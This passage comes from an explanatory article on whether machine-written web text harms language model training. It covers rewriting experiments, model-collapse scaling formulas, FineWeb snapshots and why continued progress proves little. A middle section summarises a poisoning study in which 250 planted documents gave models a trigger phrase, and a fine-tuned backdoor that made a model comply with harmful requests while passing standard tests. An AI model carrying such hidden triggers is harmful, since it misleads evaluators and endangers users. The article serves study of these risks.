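At the larger data sizes, a model trained on one part rewritten text and two parts crawled text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than one trained on crawled text alone. The 30% figure for the best share of synthetic text is approximate, because the mixtures listed for the detailed search include none between 20% and 50%.

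Larger models did not always produce better training text. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further gain, and its clear-English rewrites were consistently worse. Adding synthetic text to the crawl helped even though the crawl was closer to the test texts in word frequencies than any of the synthetic sets, so resemblance to the test material does not explain the results.

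These findings bear on the theory of model collapse through a formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to their results. For a model of fixed size,

loss = B/Dᵝ + E

D is the amount of training data, and B, β and E are numbers estimated separately for each mixture. More data shrinks the first term but does not change E, the floor. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that a fixed share of synthetic data raises the floor. Kang and colleagues extended the formula to cover model size and estimated a lower floor for every mixture of synthetic and crawled text than for the crawl alone. They take this as evidence against the claim that any synthetic text must eventually make a model worse.

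The conflict is smaller than it looks. The theory compares synthetic data with perfect samples of what the model should learn, but an unfiltered crawl differs systematically from encyclopaedias and books, and rewriting may remove some of those differences. The floors are also extrapolations from models much smaller than commercial ones, and each model was trained only once, so the experiment did not test repeated generations.

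A content farm's paraphrase of a news story resembles the rewritten pages in these tests, and an article generated from a search phrase resembles the textbook chapters, the kind that did worst. Machine-written pages in a crawl still differ from the test text, partly because Kang and colleagues asked their model for accuracy and clarity, while spammers ask for pages that rank high in search results. Loss also doesn't measure whether the training text is true, since a model can get better at predicting good prose by training on a well-written article about a pension payment that does not exist.

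### A small number of planted documents

The experiments so far vary a large part of the training text, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied a tiny part. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In the main test, the model produced gibberish when the prompt contained the phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

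Planting 250 documents in the training data created a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but planting 100 did not. The 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the documents' smaller share of the training text.

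"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description of the number of planted documents needed. The team tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the minimum could have doubled between the smallest and largest models without showing up in the final results. Better evidence is that, during training, the backdoor appeared after models of every size had seen a similar number of planted documents.

The result has several limits:

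- The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of this disagree.
- In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.
- The planted documents went straight into the training text, so they did not have to get past a crawler or a filter.
- Commercial models can be far larger than 13 billion parameters.

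Anthropic itself describes the finding as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

Planting a false claim also differs from planting an unusual phrase. An unusual phrase has hardly any other meaning in the training text, so little there conflicts with the planted documents. A claim that a well-known president banned a social network competes with everything else in the training text about that president. The 250-document result therefore does not show that any model has learned false claims from the Pravda network, but it does undermine the assumption that planted text always becomes harmless as the training corpus grows.

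### Successive snapshots of the web

Experiments with laboratory mixtures do not show how changes in the web itself affect models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an article about building the corpus of that name, comes closest to a natural experiment. The company trained two models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Every model had 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 27 billion tokens, after basic filtering and deduplication. Differences in scores should therefore come mostly from the snapshots.

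Some snapshots produced much worse models than others, and the most recent ones did well. Hugging Face wondered whether text from ChatGPT was helping, and counted typical chatbot phrases in the snapshots. The counts were roughly level until spring 2023 and then rose steeply. If machine-written text were very harmful, the snapshots with the most of it should have produced worse models, but they did not. The company concludes only that such text does not seem to do drastic harm, and warns that this may not hold for much larger training runs.

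Even that modest conclusion rests on snapshots that end in spring 2024, when machine-written pages were still a small share of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of pages were partly or wholly machine-written in August 2026, and working back from its growth rates gives roughly 8% for spring 2024. In the tweet experiment, a 20% share of junk did almost no harm, so an 8% share of mostly fluent text would be unlikely to cause a visible drop.

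Snapshots also differ in other ways, including which sites the crawler visited. Hugging Face checked the most common web addresses and leaked test questions for an explanation of the score differences, but found nothing conclusive. If unknown causes can change scores a lot, they could hide a small effect of machine-written text or create a false one. The tests may also be biased towards such text, because chatbots produce many tidy explanations like those needed to answer exam questions.

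Repeating the comparison on snapshots from 2025 and 2026 would test a larger dose of AI-written text. A cleaner design would train two models on the same number of tokens from a single snapshot, one using all the pages and the other excluding those that an AI-text detector flags. A third model, trained after removing an equal number of random pages on the same subjects instead, would show whether any difference came from authorship or from a change in subject matter.

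### The argument from continued progress

Language models have improved greatly since ChatGPT's release, even as machine-written text has spread across the web. This progress refutes the forecast that new models would soon be worse than old ones, but it does not show that machine-written text does no harm, because developers changed much else at the same time. If machine-written text in the training data lowered scores on some test by two points a year and other improvements raised them by ten, people would see a steady gain of eight.

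Better filters are one such improvement. Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens from either FineWeb or its educational subset. Using the educational subset raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and the score on the science questions that Xing's team also used from 46% to 57%. An improvement this large in filtering could offset a considerable decline in the quality of the raw crawl.

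Developers also rely less on raw web crawls than they once did. They license text from publishers and generate their own. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method for turning existing training text into large synthetic datasets and applies it to mathematical reasoning. The work was a response to concern that good training text is running out. Progress that comes from licensed or synthetic text is weak evidence about the effect of content farms.

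More computing power has a similar effect. Kang and colleagues' full formula adds a term for the number of parameters, N:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

A model can improve while its training text gets worse, because larger models and more data reduce the first two terms. In an invented example, those terms together fall from 0.40 to 0.30 while worse text raises the floor, E, from 1.70 to 1.72. The loss still falls, from 2.10 to 2.02, but with cleaner text it would have fallen to 2.00.

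Later training stages can hide damage from earlier ones. In one of Xing's tests, Llama scored 29.6 on long texts right after training on popular short posts. Training on the 5,000 instruction examples then raised the score to 71.8, compared with 91.3 for the original model. Testing only the finished model would have shown less than a third of the initial drop.

Continued progress therefore suggests only that any harm to general ability has so far been smaller than the gains from everything else. Some of the cost may not appear in test scores, because developers bear it as spending on filtering, licences and computing time.

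### General ability and specific false claims

Average scores can miss narrow damage. Suppose a model learns the false pension story, and one question in a test of 10,000 depends on it. The error lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, which no one would notice, but a pensioner who asks the model about that payment gets a wrong answer every time.

Souly and colleagues observed something similar when they planted examples during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. The model complied with harmful requests when the trigger phrase was present, but its scores on standard ability tests barely changed. Those tests never included the phrase, so they could not detect the problem.

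The tweet experiment contains a less deliberate example of text that looks good and leaves general ability intact but still changes a model in important ways. After Llama trained only on the posts that GPT-4o-mini had labelled high-quality, its scores for science and long texts were within a point of the original model's, but its risk score for complying with harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 83.8.

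Researchers therefore need two kinds of test. Broad tests can detect a general decline, which keyword lists or floods of very short posts might cause. To detect harm from false claims, researchers need to identify particular claims in the training text, ask the model about them in several wordings, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the pages containing those claims. They also need to turn off web search, because otherwise a false answer might come from a page the model has just retrieved.
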